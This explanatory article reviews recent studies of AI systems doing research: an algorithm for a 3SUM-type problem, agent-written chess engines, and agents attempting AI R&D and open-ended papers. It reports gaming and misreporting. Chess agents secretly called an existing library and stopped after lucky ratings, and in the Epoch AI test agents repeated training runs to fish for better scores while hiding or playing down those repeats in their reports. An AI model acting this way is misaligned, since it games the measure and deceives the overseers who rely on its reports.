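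The practical gain is essentially zero for now. On a list of a billion numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 reduces the number of steps by 1.6%, before overhead. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10^376 numbers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the overheads "enormous" but expect better exponents to follow. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month.

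They also describe the discovery in unusual detail. An Anthropic employee was using an internal Claude research model to look into open problems in cryptography. The model was asked to check and improve some proposed codes that relied on one of these problems being hard, but it developed a fast algorithm for the problem instead. The session produced 16 million tokens with no human input. The two authors then simplified and strengthened the algorithm and worked out further consequences. After the paper was complete, Anthropic used a model to check the main results in Lean.

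Generating sixteen million tokens takes little compute by current standards. At two operations per parameter for each token, even a model with ten trillion parameters would have needed about 3×10^20 operations, less than a millionth of the largest training run known to Epoch AI. This estimate excludes the compute used to reprocess earlier text and to run any failed sessions, whose number is not public. Most of the compute behind the discovery probably went into training the model, as with a chess network that a laptop can run but could not have trained. It is unknown how much of the model's ability came from that compute and how much from better training methods.

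### Chess engines written by agents

A chess program has some parts that are either right or wrong, like proofs and matrix methods, and others that are harder to judge. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) asked coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to write chess engines from scratch, without giving them any chess knowledge. The agents produced 34 engines in 17 languages, including COBOL, the typesetting language LaTeX and Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. Each language had at least one working engine.

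The agents could test move generation exactly, because chess programmers publish the number of possible move sequences from standard positions. From the starting position, there are 20 after one ply (a move by one player), 400 after two and 8,902 after three. An engine that mishandles castling or promotion will give a wrong count in a position where those moves can arise. The agents wrote tests of this kind without being told to.

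The agents found playing strength much harder to measure. Their estimates were typically 200 to 1,100 Elo points too high, because they played too few games and gave the engines too little time per move. Ten games between equal players, with no draws, give a rating with a standard error of about 110 points. Chance alone would make some estimates too low, but an agent that stops working when its engine's rating looks good will tend to stop after a lucky result. In a few cases the agents cheated by calling an existing chess library.

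The strongest engines reached about 1900 to 2100 Elo and were all written in widely used languages that compile to fast machine code. Rebel scored 2415 on a 1994 Pentium, though on a different rating list. The agents relied on known techniques such as alpha-beta pruning, so they reproduced existing computer science rather than adding to it. Acher and Jézéquel estimate that a typical engine cost $2 to $30 in a common language and $60 to $480 in a harder one.

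### Research without a quick test

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent something new in AI research. Two models tried to match a recent technique they had not seen, in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time to develop its own training method and improve on a strong existing one.

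GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods. A more generous count gives 35%, but Sol's method also made training slower. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would produce a better score, and their reports hid or played down the repeats. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

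A shortage of compute does not explain why these agents failed where Claude had succeeded with 3SUM. If each GPU carried out 3×10^14 operations a second, 3,000 GPU-hours would allow about 3×10^21 operations, ten times the generous estimate for writing the 3SUM session's output. The agents also had a clear score to improve, but each measurement required a compute-intensive training run and varied by chance. They could therefore try far fewer ideas than AlphaEvolve can, and could not be sure which ones had worked.

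A lack of ideas was not the only obstacle, since newer models still did not match the human technique's results even though their training data probably included it. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the technique from memory, while Fable 5.1 abandoned the same approach after several failed experiments.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent without giving it a score to improve. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personalities of language models and one about detecting when data has changed. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time to write a paper on each. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the agent's versions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

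The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents lacked judgment. They started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original researchers, but dropped them after small tests on poor data. In one project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

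Both agents used less than half of their model budget, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that compute is not the bottleneck for such agents. They also have difficulty choosing good research questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents picked their own topics and completed five papers, but AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty low.

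The sample is only two papers, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them. However, a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. The agents' own AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Developers could use such reviewers to train better research agents if the reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad. Both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

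Agents do much better at AI research when a fixed measure of success is available. Kirgis and colleagues list several such tasks on which agents beat human experts, including speeding up the training of small language models. In the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the same team expect rapid progress on such tasks but argue that the remaining work will limit the overall pace. If agents made half of all research work a hundred times faster and left the other half unchanged, research overall would be only about twice as fast.
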